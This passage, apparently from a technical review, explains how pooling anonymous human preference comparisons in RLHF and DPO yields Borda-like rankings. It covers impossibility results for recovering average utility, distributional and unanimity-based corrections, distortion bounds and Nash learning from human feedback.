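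Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices therefore gives this information a low score, even though it only slightly inconveniences the majority and matters a great deal to the rest. But percentiles also limit the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, which can be a safeguard.

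Numerical ratings give a different result. Suppose each agent reports a utility u(a) for every option a, and the analyst chooses the scores r(a) that minimise the average squared error, (r(a) − u(a))². The best score for each option is the mean of its ratings, so least-squares fitting recovers average utility. An option's score also doesn't depend on which other options are in the data. However, the ratings must be utilities on a common scale, which asking everyone to use the numbers 1 to 7 does not ensure.

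The two methods disagree in an example about summaries from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Three equally common types of user assign these utilities:

| Length | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Users answer with Bradley–Terry noise. Users of types A and C prefer a medium summary to a short one 73% of the time, but users of type B do so only 5% of the time. Medium's average win rate against short is therefore 50.3%, and by symmetry it is the same against long. Short and long summaries each beat the other half the time. The Borda score is about 0.503 for medium and 0.498 for each of the others, so the pooled fit ranks medium highest even though it has the lowest average utility.

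However, medium's fitted score exceeds the others by only 0.013, and doubling the odds of a medium summary would take a β of about 54. The fit mainly loses the information here that short and long summaries are better on average. Medium's lead also depends on how noisy the users are, even if their utilities stay the same. If they never made mistakes, medium would win 67% of its comparisons and the other two 42% each. If they were twice as noisy, medium would win 48% and fall to last place.

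Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled fit does rank options by average utility. Each agent's deviation from the group's average utility for an option must be independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, with a mild further condition to rule out odd cases. These assumptions describe random misjudgements fairly well. They describe tastes less well, since someone who likes long summaries tends to dislike short ones, and some responses divide people much more than others.

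The pooled fit can rank options differently from average utility even when the majority favours the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Suppose option a is worth 10 to six agents and 0 to the other four. Option b is worth 3 to nine agents and 1 to the tenth, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option a beats each alternative with 60% of the votes, and b beats c with 90%, so majority voting and average utility give the same ranking, a, b, c. But b's large win over c gives it a Borda score of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for a, so the pooled fit puts b first.

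### The ranking depends on which pairs people compare

In the colour example, red leads because every voter prefers it to green. If red is compared with blue more than twice as often as either is compared with green, the pooled fit puts blue first, even though no voter has changed their mind. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it makes the win rates more precise without changing their weights.

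Shirali and colleagues state the general rule that if both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, a pooled fit ranks each response by its chance of beating another draw from that distribution. They give an example with two equally common types of user.

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

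When users compare responses 1 and 2 directly, 49.8% choose response 1. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57% of the time and response 2 wins 52%. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% therefore moves the top position from response 2 to response 1.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when some set of scores reproduces every win rate, the fitted model recovers the win rates of all the pairs in the data, however often each pair was sampled. When agents disagree, usually no such set of scores exists, so the sampling frequencies affect the result.

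In RLHF, a language model normally generates the responses that annotators compare. A response's score then reflects how often people prefer it to that model's typical output, so changing the model or its sampling settings could change the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same. Near-duplicate responses can also change the ranking, because each version counts as a separate opponent.

Xiao and colleagues offer a partial defence of standard practice. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair, so every win rate in the data is 0 or 1 and an option's Borda score is the number of alternatives it beats. Their theorem guarantees that if one option beats all the others in these labels, the fit puts it first. But single labels may not represent the population. Suppose a randomly chosen voter labels each pair of colours. Red then beats both alternatives with probability 40%,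 while blue, the majority's first choice, does so with probability 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal.

### How often sampling matters in survey data

Shirali and colleagues also looked for the problem in real opinions, using 1,519 questions with at least three answers from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way. To get each group's utility for each answer, they treated the share of the group choosing that answer as proportional to e^utility. They then used these utilities to calculate the Borda ranking under equal sampling and looked for the smallest change in sampling that would alter it.

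The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136 (9%). Shirali and colleagues measured the size of a change in sampling by total variation distance, the share of the sampling probability that has to move from some answers to others. In half of the 306 cases, a distance of about 0.23 was enough to change the ranking. If four answers were sampled at 25% each, that would mean moving 23 percentage points from some answers to others, which is a substantial change but easy to make by accident.

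In answer to one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was the second or third most common answer in each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability also changed the Borda winner.

These figures show what some change in sampling could do, and the search allowed very lopsided distributions. For the other 80% of questions, no such change would alter the ranking. The Borda and average-utility rankings also agreed on most questions. Shirali and colleagues think this may be because the three groups often answered alike. Survey answers are also an imperfect stand-in for chatbot responses. A person who says they are "not too likely" to buy an electric car is describing their own plans, not proposing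 an outcome for everyone. Sorting people into three political groups also hides much of the variation between individuals, so the analysis may understate how much people disagree.

### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO starts from the formula for RLHF's ideal optimum. Solving it for the score gives

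r(y) = (1/β) log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. DPO puts these differences into the Bradley–Terry loss and chooses the new probabilities that minimise it. This is the earlier minimisation with the scores written differently, so the first-order condition is the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the ratio of new to old probability ranks responses by Borda score. The new probabilities may rank them differently, since a response that was very common before training can remain the most common afterwards. A related method, identity preference optimization, uses the Borda score directly as its objective.

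They also measured the effect in a simulation with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Three types of simulated user preferred long, short and medium-length text, and a randomly chosen type labeled each comparison. A standard reward model agreed with the true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO agreed on 67.4%. These figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7% with labels on which all three types agreed and a loss designed to recover average utility. Pooling therefore did some harm, but most of DPO's errors remained after the correction, so they must have had other causes.

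### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to notice that a single score conceals a conflict. The model assigns each response a range of possible utilities. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a beats b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

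where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values. Both learn from ordinary anonymous comparisons. A response that wins about half the time against strong and weak opponents alike will tend to get a large s, because no single score explains such a record.

The first experiment used artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Those above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.79, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while option 0.79 wins 89%. The standard model's estimates closely followed the Borda scores, while the distributional models correctly assigned a wide spread to the options above 0.8.

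To summarise how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they compute

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An r² near 1 means that the responses explain almost all the variation in utility, and a low r² suggests hidden context. HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The normal version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the conflict between the two instructions lowered r² on the combined data, even though the model was not told which labels followed which instruction.

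The spread can also guide decisions. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. Ranking answers by the ten-value model's mean raised this to 32%, but ranking them by its 1st percentile, which penalises answers that score badly under either instruction, lowered it to 13%. On harmless prompts, the ten-value model was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model.

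This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict, but the researchers partly created the conflict themselves. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which instruction the annotator had followed, so the context wasn't really hidden. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data according to the opposite instruction. The experiment also involved two instructions rather than a population with many different tastes, and it tested reward models without using them to train chatbots.

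A wide spread doesn't show whether annotators were careless or had opposed values, because the comparisons are still anonymous. The model also draws the utilities of the two responses independently, even though one person's tastes link them. For example, someone who likes a long summary tends to dislike a short one. The method is therefore better suited to flagging responses for closer inspection than to measuring how many people hold each view.

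Some later work models how preferences differ between people. Shirali and colleagues list methods that infer a hidden variable for each user, estimate the distribution of preferences across a population, or produce several policies with different trade-offs. Other work changes the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews loss functions that approximate the Copeland rule, which scores each option by how many alternatives it beats by majority, and the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that conflicts least with the pairwise votes.

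However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points for positions in each agent's ranking, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed from pairwise win rates. For example, if one agent ranks three options *bac* and another ranks them *cab*, every pair splits evenly and neither agent ranks *a* first. If the rankings are *abc* and *cba* instead, every pair still splits evenly, but one agent ranks *a* first. A rule that counts first places would score *a* differently in the two cases, even though the win rates are the same.

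## Why anonymous comparisons do not fix the average-utility ranking

Pairwise win rates do not determine average utility. Suppose 70% of agents prefer option *a* to option *b* by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer *b* by 3 units. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so *b* has the higher average utility. With Bradley–Terry noise, the agents who prefer *a* choose it 73.1% of the time, and those who prefer *b* choose *a* 4.7% of the time. Overall, *a* wins 52.6% of the comparisons despite its lower average utility.

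Now suppose every agent prefers a by 0.104. Option a again wins 52.6% of the comparisons, but it also has the higher average utility. As Pukdee and colleagues point out, comparison data contain no preference information beyond each pair's win rate. Anonymous data from these two populations therefore look the same, however much the analyst collects. A method that ranks the options from such data will be wrong about the mixed population if it puts a first and about the uniform one if it puts b first.

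This happens because the logistic function is S-shaped. An agent who prefers an option by 3 units chooses it 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can add at most 5 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues explain that one can reliably infer the average utility difference from win rates only if the chance of choosing an option is linear in the utility difference. For example, if each unit of utility difference added 10 percentage points to a starting chance of 50%, a would win 48% of the comparisons in the mixed population, and b would correctly come first.

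The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when preferences are weak, the fitted difference stays close to the true average. If we divide all the utilities in the mixed population by ten, a wins 49.5% of the comparisons, and the fitted difference is −0.019, compared with a true average of −0.020. The error is large only if some agents have preferences so strong that they choose the same way almost every time.

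### The impossibility theorem

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the average-utility ranking of two or more options without information about the annotators. Their definition of learning only requires that, given enough comparisons, the algorithm produce the right ranking somewhat more often than a random guess would. The number of comparisons it needs may depend on the average utilities, but not on how utilities vary between annotators.

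Their simplest proof uses a population in which most agents are indifferent. If everyone prefers a by 1 unit, a wins 73% of the comparisons. Suppose instead that 99% of agents are indifferent and 1% prefer a by 100 units. The average difference is still 1, but a now wins only 50.5%. Making the minority smaller and its preferences stronger brings the data as close to coin flips as we like without changing the average. The same construction works when the average favours b. The two cases then produce nearly identical data, so an algorithm with a fixed number of comparisons can't reliably tell which option has the higher average utility.

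The diluted win rate is still slightly higher for the option with the higher average utility, so a large enough dataset would reveal the ranking, but nobody could say in advance how large it would have to be. In the opening example, no amount of data would reveal the ranking.

Two earlier theorems cover narrower cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data and agents who never make mistakes, so the win rate is just the share of agents who prefer an option, however strongly they prefer it. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that with two equally common annotators and Bradley–Terry noise, any algorithm's estimate of the annotators' average utilities can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, if both annotators choose option a two-thirds of the time, the average utility difference between the two options is 0.69. If one chooses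 a 99.9% of the time and the other 33.4%, the win rate is still about two-thirds, but the average difference is 3.1.

That theorem is about the size of the scores. With two equally common types of agent, the option that wins more than half of the comparisons always has the higher average utility, because the logistic function is symmetric. The comparisons can put two options in the wrong order only if the groups differ in size, as in the opening example, or if there are more than two types.

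The theorem by Shirali and colleagues assumes that a randomly drawn agent makes each comparison, and that the chance of each choice varies continuously with the difference in that agent's utility between the two options. It sets no limit on how strongly agents feel or how many types of agent exist. An analyst who can justify such limits may be able to do better. For example, bounds on the utilities limit how much average utility a wrong choice can lose.

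### Assumptions that make the average recoverable

Having more options can help if the number of types is known. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem does not contradict earlier positive results by Zhang and colleagues, which require enough options. With two equally common types and two options, there are two unknown utility differences but only one win rate. With five options, there are eight unknown differences and ten win rates. This count shows only that recovering the differences is possible in principle, and it depends on the analyst being right about the number of types and the form of the noise.

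*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) recovers the average-utility ranking from a single comparison per agent. In its model, an agent's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's numerical features. The agent's weights form a unit vector θ, and agents choose without noise.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options, and let q be the first option's feature vector minus the second's. The record is q if the agent chooses the first option and −q if it chooses the second. For an agent with weights θ, the average record over all directions of q points along θ, and its length is the same for every agent (2/π with two features and q of length 1). Averaging the records over the whole population therefore gives the average θ times a known constant, and the average θ ranks every option by average utility.

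This works because it assumes that every agent's vector has the same length, meaning that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. An agent who cares intensely about every feature then counts the same as one who barely cares about any. Like rescaling each agent's utilities to a range from 0 to 1, this assumes how people's utilities compare. The method also requires pairs of options that differ in any direction the analyst chooses, which is hard to achieve with real chatbot responses.

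One comparison per agent is still not enough to learn how widely utilities vary. Suppose half of one population has weights (1, 0) and half has (−1, 0), while a second population is split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Almost every question divides both populations 50–50. But an option with features (1, 0) is worth +1 or −1 to each agent in the first population and 0 to everyone in the second. Applying a welfare measure that penalises inequality would require telling these cases apart. Ge and colleagues prove that the whole distribution of types can be identified from two comparisons per agent, or from one if agents respond only when their preference is strong.

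### Why the average rather than the minimum

Shirali and colleagues also use the limits of comparison data to argue for average utility as the target. Adding a constant to all of one agent's utilities changes none of that agent's choices, so many sets of utilities fit the data equally well, even if an analyst knows exactly how often each agent would choose each option. In the table below, agent 1 prefers b by 2 units and agent 2 prefers a by 1 unit, both before and after we add 10 to agent 1's utilities.

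| Option | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 5 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| b | 4, 4 | **8** | **4** | **16** |
| a, after adding 10 | 12, 5 | 17 | **5** | **60** |
| b, after adding 10 | 14, 4 | **18** | 4 | 56 |

The sum favours b either way, while the minimum and the product switch to a. Shirali and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a rule computes the group's value for an option from the agents' utilities for that option, and gives the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the data, it must rank options by a weighted sum.

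The proof uses the fact that the ranking cannot depend on utility levels. If the group is indifferent to a change that raises agent 1's utility by two units and lowers agent 2's by three, it must be indifferent to that change from any starting point. With a mild condition such as continuity, this implies that one agent's gains always trade against another's losses at the same rate, as in a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they think unequal ones need strong justification, although they accept that a policy maker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

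A reference option in the data, such as refusing to answer, can supply the zero point that the Nash product needs. Each agent's utility for an option is then measured as its gap from the utility of refusal. This gap can be estimated from choices, and adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities does not change it. If everyone prefers every other option to refusal, the product of these gaps gives the same ranking for all sets of utilities that fit the choices. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only rules that evaluate each option separately. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda score falls outside the theorem for the same reason.

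Ranking options by the lowest utility any agent gets also requires that the reference option leave all the agents equally well off and that a unit of utility mean the same for each of them. The agents' choices don't establish either condition, so an advocate of this ranking would need other evidence, such as income or health data, or an explicit moral judgement.

But the argument for the average also relies on a common unit, which comes from assuming that all agents' choices are equally noisy. If agent 2's choices are three times as noisy as the analyst thought, the same choice frequencies imply that agent 2 prefers a by 3 units rather than 1, and the sum then favours a. If the ranking had to stay the same for every combination of noise levels, the only weighted sums left would be those that give all the weight to one agent. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer the average when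 agents share a unit but have no common zero. It is a weak objection to giving priority to the worst off, since an analyst who accepts one unproven assumption about comparing people could also accept another.

### Linking two answers to one agent

Asking each agent the question twice distinguishes the two populations in the opening example. In the mixed population, 37.5% of agents choose a both times, compared with 27.7% in the uniform one. The difference, 0.098, is the variance across agents in the probability of choosing a.

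Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO. Let m be the average utility difference between two responses and V the variance of that difference across agents. A Taylor expansion gives

average of σ(difference) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

Standard DPO uses only σ(m), as if all agents had the same utilities. The correction adds the variance term. The researchers estimate V by dividing the variance in the chance of choosing a by σ′(m)². They also prove that no estimator that minimises a loss summed over individual comparisons can recover V from anonymous data. Most practical learning methods are of this kind.

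Annotators don't have to do the tedious work of answering the same question twice. The method trains an additional model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, to predict the chance of each combination of answers. It then applies this model to the case where both comparisons are the same, so the variance estimate depends on how well the model extrapolates.

A simulation of the correction used 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of user. Standard DPO favoured the responses that suited the middle type, although responses closer to the other two types' favourites had higher average utility. The corrected version favoured the higher-utility responses. A stronger correction than the formula implies brought the result even closer to the optimum, which suggests that the approximation removes only part of the error.

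In the opening example, applying the correction with the true variance in the chance of choosing a changes the estimated difference from +0.10 to about +0.17, further from the true −0.2. The variance term is zero at m = 0, so it has little effect on close contests. The pooled fit gets the sign wrong here because a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority, and the variance does not show which side feels more strongly.

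Two answers per agent about a single pair of options are not enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. Suppose half of the agents prefer a by 1.65 and half prefer b by 1.31. As before, option a wins 52.6% of the comparisons and 37.5% of agents choose it twice, but its average utility is now 0.17 higher than b's. To rule out this population, the analyst needs more answers from each agent or a further assumption, such as the linear utilities in Ge and colleagues' model.

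Other kinds of feedback can also reveal how strong preferences are. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify the population's preferences almost completely under suitable conditions. They also point to response times, which contain information about intensity that the choice itself does not. An analyst who uses response times must still distinguish people who feel strongly from people who just answer fast.

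### Labels from every type

Even in a richer dataset, where every type of user labels every pair, the option with lower average utility can win the pooled vote. In the earlier summary example, two of the three types prefer a medium summary to a short one by 1 unit and the third prefers the short one by 3, so medium wins two to one despite its lower average utility.

Shirali and colleagues show that the analyst can recover the average from the cases in which all the types agree. Let d be a type's utility difference between a and b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, so multiplying over the types gives

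P(all choose a) / P(all choose b) = e^(sum of the differences)

In the example, all three types agree on medium 2.5% of the time and on short 6.9% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of medium to short is −1, which is the sum of the three types' utility differences (1 + 1 − 3). Dividing by the number of types gives the average difference, −1/3. Short wins 73% of the unanimous cases, even though it narrowly loses the pooled vote.

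Unanimous choices on a disputed pair are informative because at least one type must choose against its own preference. All three types choose medium only if the type that strongly prefers short makes a mistake, which happens 5% of the time. All three choose short only if both of the other types make a mistake, which each does 27% of the time. The frequency of mistakes shows how strong the preferences are. If agents never made mistakes, the types would never agree about a disputed pair, and the method would have no data on it.

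This result leads to a loss function for equally common types. It multiplies the score difference in the DPO loss by the number of types and applies the loss only to unanimous cases. With unlimited data, it recovers the policy that maximizes average utility, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. However, it discards most of the labelled pairs, including 91% of them in the summary example. If ten types chose at random, they would all agree only 0.2% of the time.

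No better loss of this kind exists when there are more than three types. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a loss adds up a term for each labelled pair, depends on the responses only through the trained and starting models' probabilities, and always recovers the optimal policy, it must ignore every case with disagreement. The ratio between the frequencies of the two unanimous outcomes depends only on the average utility difference. The frequencies of split outcomes can vary a good deal between populations with the same average, so a loss that used them would give the wrong answer for some populations.

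### The experiment with Llama-3-8B

In the Llama-3-8B simulation, training with this loss raised agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO policies, compared with standard training on one random type's label per pair. Shirali and colleagues trained on 160,800 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, tested on 17,104, and averaged the results over five training runs. Agreement rose in every run, by 1.9 to 6.6 percentage points for the reward models and by 1.0 to 8.7 for the DPO policies.

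The set-up favoured the new loss. When the three types disagreed about a pair, the researchers redrew all three labels until they agreed, instead of discarding the pair. The new method therefore had as many training pairs as the baseline but used at least three times as many simulated answers. Unanimous labels are also less noisy, because the log-odds that they favour the better response are three times the average utility difference. Some of the improvement may come from these cleaner labels rather than from removing the bias that pooling causes. A baseline with the same total number of answers would help separate the two effects.

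### Averaging individual reward models

An analyst can use the disagreements by abandoning a single direct loss. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabelling the comparisons according to the average. Any direct method, such as DPO, can then learn from the new labels. This approach uses all the data and, if the individual models are accurate, recovers the average-utility ranking. The unknown constant in each type's scores doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every response's average by the same amount.

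The developer has to know each annotator's type, and has to train and store several models. The averaging also assumes that all types are equally noisy.

Strong preferences remain hard to measure even when the analyst knows who made each choice. If Carla prefers b to a by 10 units, she chooses a about once in 22,000 comparisons. If she prefers it by 5, she does so about once in 150. Telling these cases apart takes several hundred of her answers, and estimating the 10 accurately takes tens of thousands. Intermediate options make this much easier. If they divide the 10 units into five steps of 2, Carla would choose the worse option in 12% of the comparisons at each step, which a few hundred answers can measure reasonably well.

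## How much average utility a pooled fit can lose

A method that can't identify the best option may still pick one that is nearly as good. Distortion measures how far short the method can fall, as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility it achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 4 means it may achieve only a quarter of that.

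Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to compare voting rules, which use rankings and ignore how strongly voters feel. Suppose 51% of voters get a utility of 0.01 from option a and 0 from option b, while the other 49% get 0 from a and 1 from b. Option a wins the vote, but b's average utility is 96 times as high. Voting theorists usually normalise each voter's utilities to limit such extremes. Even then, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) recount in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, the distortion of any rule that names a single winner grows at least with the square of the number of options, and the distortion of the Borda count has no finite limit.

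Noisy choices reduce the loss, because people with little at stake choose almost at random. Suppose the voters above follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a utility gap of 1 gives a 99.3% chance of choosing the better option. The 51% who prefer option a then choose it only slightly more often than option b, while the 49% who prefer option b choose it nearly every time, so option b wins 74% of the comparisons.

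### Two straight lines around a curve

Gölz and colleagues assume that every agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). Here β measures how consistently agents choose, unlike the β used earlier for the strength of training. The data contain unlimited comparisons, but each agent may supply only one.

If σ were a straight line, win rates would reveal average utilities. The key lemma replaces the curve with two straight lines that bound it. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

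σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(Lu − ℓv), with L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

When u is larger than v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope L. When u is smaller, the curve lies below the chord of slope ℓ that joins its value at −β to its midpoint. Since L is at least ℓ, the right-hand side is an upper bound in both cases. Swapping the two options gives a matching lower bound.

Both bounds are linear, so they survive averaging over agents. Write U(a) for the average utility of a and p(a, b) for its win rate against b. At β = 5 the lemma becomes

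p(a, b) − ½ ≤ 1.25 U(a) − 0.493 U(b)

If a wins at least half of its comparisons with b, the left side is not negative, so U(b) is at most 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times U(a). For any β this factor is

L/ℓ = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The pooled fit needs the lemma twice. With a free score for each option and no limit on how far training can go, it puts all the probability on the option with the highest Borda score, which may lose its direct contest with the best option. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare both with a random option from the data. Call the Borda winner w, the best option x, and the average utility of a random option Ū. The proof at β = 5 goes as follows:

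1. The average Borda score is ½, so w scores at least ½ against a random option. By the lemma, Ū is at most 2.53 U(w).
2. The Borda score of w is at least that of x. The upper bound for w and the lower bound for x together give 1.25 U(w) + 0.757 Ū ≥ 0.493 U(x).
3. Replacing Ū with 2.53 U(w) gives U(x) ≤ 6.4 U(w).

The result is the square of the earlier factor. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations with at least three options and an unfavourable choice of which pairs to compare, which give a lower limit on the pooled fit's distortion. The last column below gives the range that must contain the true worst case.

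| β | Chance of choosing the worse option at a utility gap of 1 | L/ℓ | Distortion of the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

For large β, the lower limit grows roughly like β and the upper limit like β²/4. Nobody has closed this gap in the general case.

### A loss that no method can avoid

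The factor L/ℓ is also the least distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per agent. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every win rate is one half. For example, at β = 5, 19.9% of agents assign a utility of 1 to option a and 0 to every other option, while the remaining 80.1% assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other option. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses the other option 62% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons overall. The other options tie with each other because each agent values them equally.

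Option a has an average utility of 0.199, and every other option has 0.080. The ratio is about 2.5, and it approaches 2.53 if we lower the majority's 0.1 towards zero and shrink the minority to keep the win rates equal. The data are fair coin flips, so they would look the same if any other option were the special one. With 100 options, no method can in general pick the special one more than 1% of the time.

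Several answers from each agent could reveal the minority, because its members repeatedly choose option a, but most familiar methods would not use this information. If we raise the majority's 0.1 very slightly, option a narrowly loses to every other option. The same limit then applies to any method that gives such an option no more than an equal share of the probability. The Borda count meets this condition, which voting theorists normally consider desirable.

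### Maximal lotteries

The factor applies twice to the pooled fit because its winner may lose to the best option. It would apply only once to a method whose choice never lost to any option. No single option has this property when majority preferences form a cycle, but some lottery over the options always does.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options such that a draw from it beats a draw from any other distribution at least half the time. One always exists. Suppose two players each name an option, and the payoff is the winner's margin in the pooled comparisons. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a mixed strategy that never loses on average, and this strategy is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with developing it. If one option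 beats all the others, the lottery always selects it. In the earlier example with three colours, the lottery selects blue, while the pooled fit selects red.

The lottery wins at least half the time against the best option, so applying the lemma once shows that the lottery's distortion is at most L/ℓ. This bound is 2.53 at β = 5, and no method can guarantee a smaller distortion.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then train the language model's policy, the rule that gives each possible response a probability, so that no competing policy beats it on average. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game. In one version of the algorithm, the model competes against a blend of its current and initial policies.

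The main example has three types of people. One type always prefers b to a, another a to c, and the third c to b. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs and chooses by coin toss. If the first type makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, a reward model ranks a highest, and unrestricted training produces only a. If the first type's share rises to 35.3%, training produces only b. The Nash solution changes much less. It gives a and b a probability of 34.3% each in the first case and 32.3% each in the second, with c making up the rest.

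A preference model is also less sensitive than a reward model to which pairs people compare, because it can learn each pair's win rate separately.

Although the Nash solution has the better guarantee, the pooled fit can select an option with higher average utility for some populations. Suppose 70% of agents have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for options a, b, c and d, and 30% have 0, 3, 0 and 0. (Dividing by 3 puts these on the 0-to-1 scale with β = 3.) Option a wins 53% of its comparisons with b and 77% with each of the others, so the maximal lottery always selects a. Option b wins 80% of its comparisons with each of c and d, which gives it the highest Borda score, so the pooled fit selects b. The average utility is 1.6 for b and 1.4 for a.

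### Staying near a starting model

Since RLHF penalises drift from the starting model, the natural benchmark is the best policy within the same drift limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the same factor of L/ℓ against this benchmark, for any starting model, drift limit and choice of pairs. The same proof works because the equilibrium policy still wins at least half the time against the best permitted policy.

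Reward-based training can do far worse. Here is a case with β = 10, built on their construction.

| Option | One agent in 2,000 | Everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c 0.055% of the time and a only 0.037%, because the tiny minority likes b so much. In direct comparisons, a beats b 73% of the time. If c appears in the data more than about 2,700 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c outweigh those between a and b, and the pooled fit scores b above a.

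This error does harm only if training can't move the model to c, which has the highest score. Suppose the starting model produces a and b half the time each and almost never produces c. The drift limit then prevents any real increase in c but still allows a complete shift from a to b. Training makes this shift, and average utility ends up around 200 times lower than if the model had shifted to a. Nash learning could lose at most a factor of 5.

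Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same weakness because it has the same ideal solution. If the data collector chooses the two options in each pair jointly rather than independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list, although they do not show that this has happened.

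The exponential loss requires a huge mismatch between the data and the starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the loss. The paper analyzes RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the policy is trained on them. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an option's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting model. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion is roughly proportional to βB. If the comparisons come from the starting model, distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

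The two results are consistent because the original proof uses an extreme mismatch, in which the starting model's probability of c is below 10^(−19,000) at β = 10. In their lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues conclude that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

This explains well why pooled training can work when developers collect comparisons of their own model's responses. It is less reassuring about reusing old datasets of other models' responses. B can also be large when responses are long. If the words in a 500-word response are, on average, twice as likely under the model that produced the data as under the starting model, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response is about 350. A bound proportional to 350β guarantees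 very little, though the actual loss may be small.

### Reading the bounds

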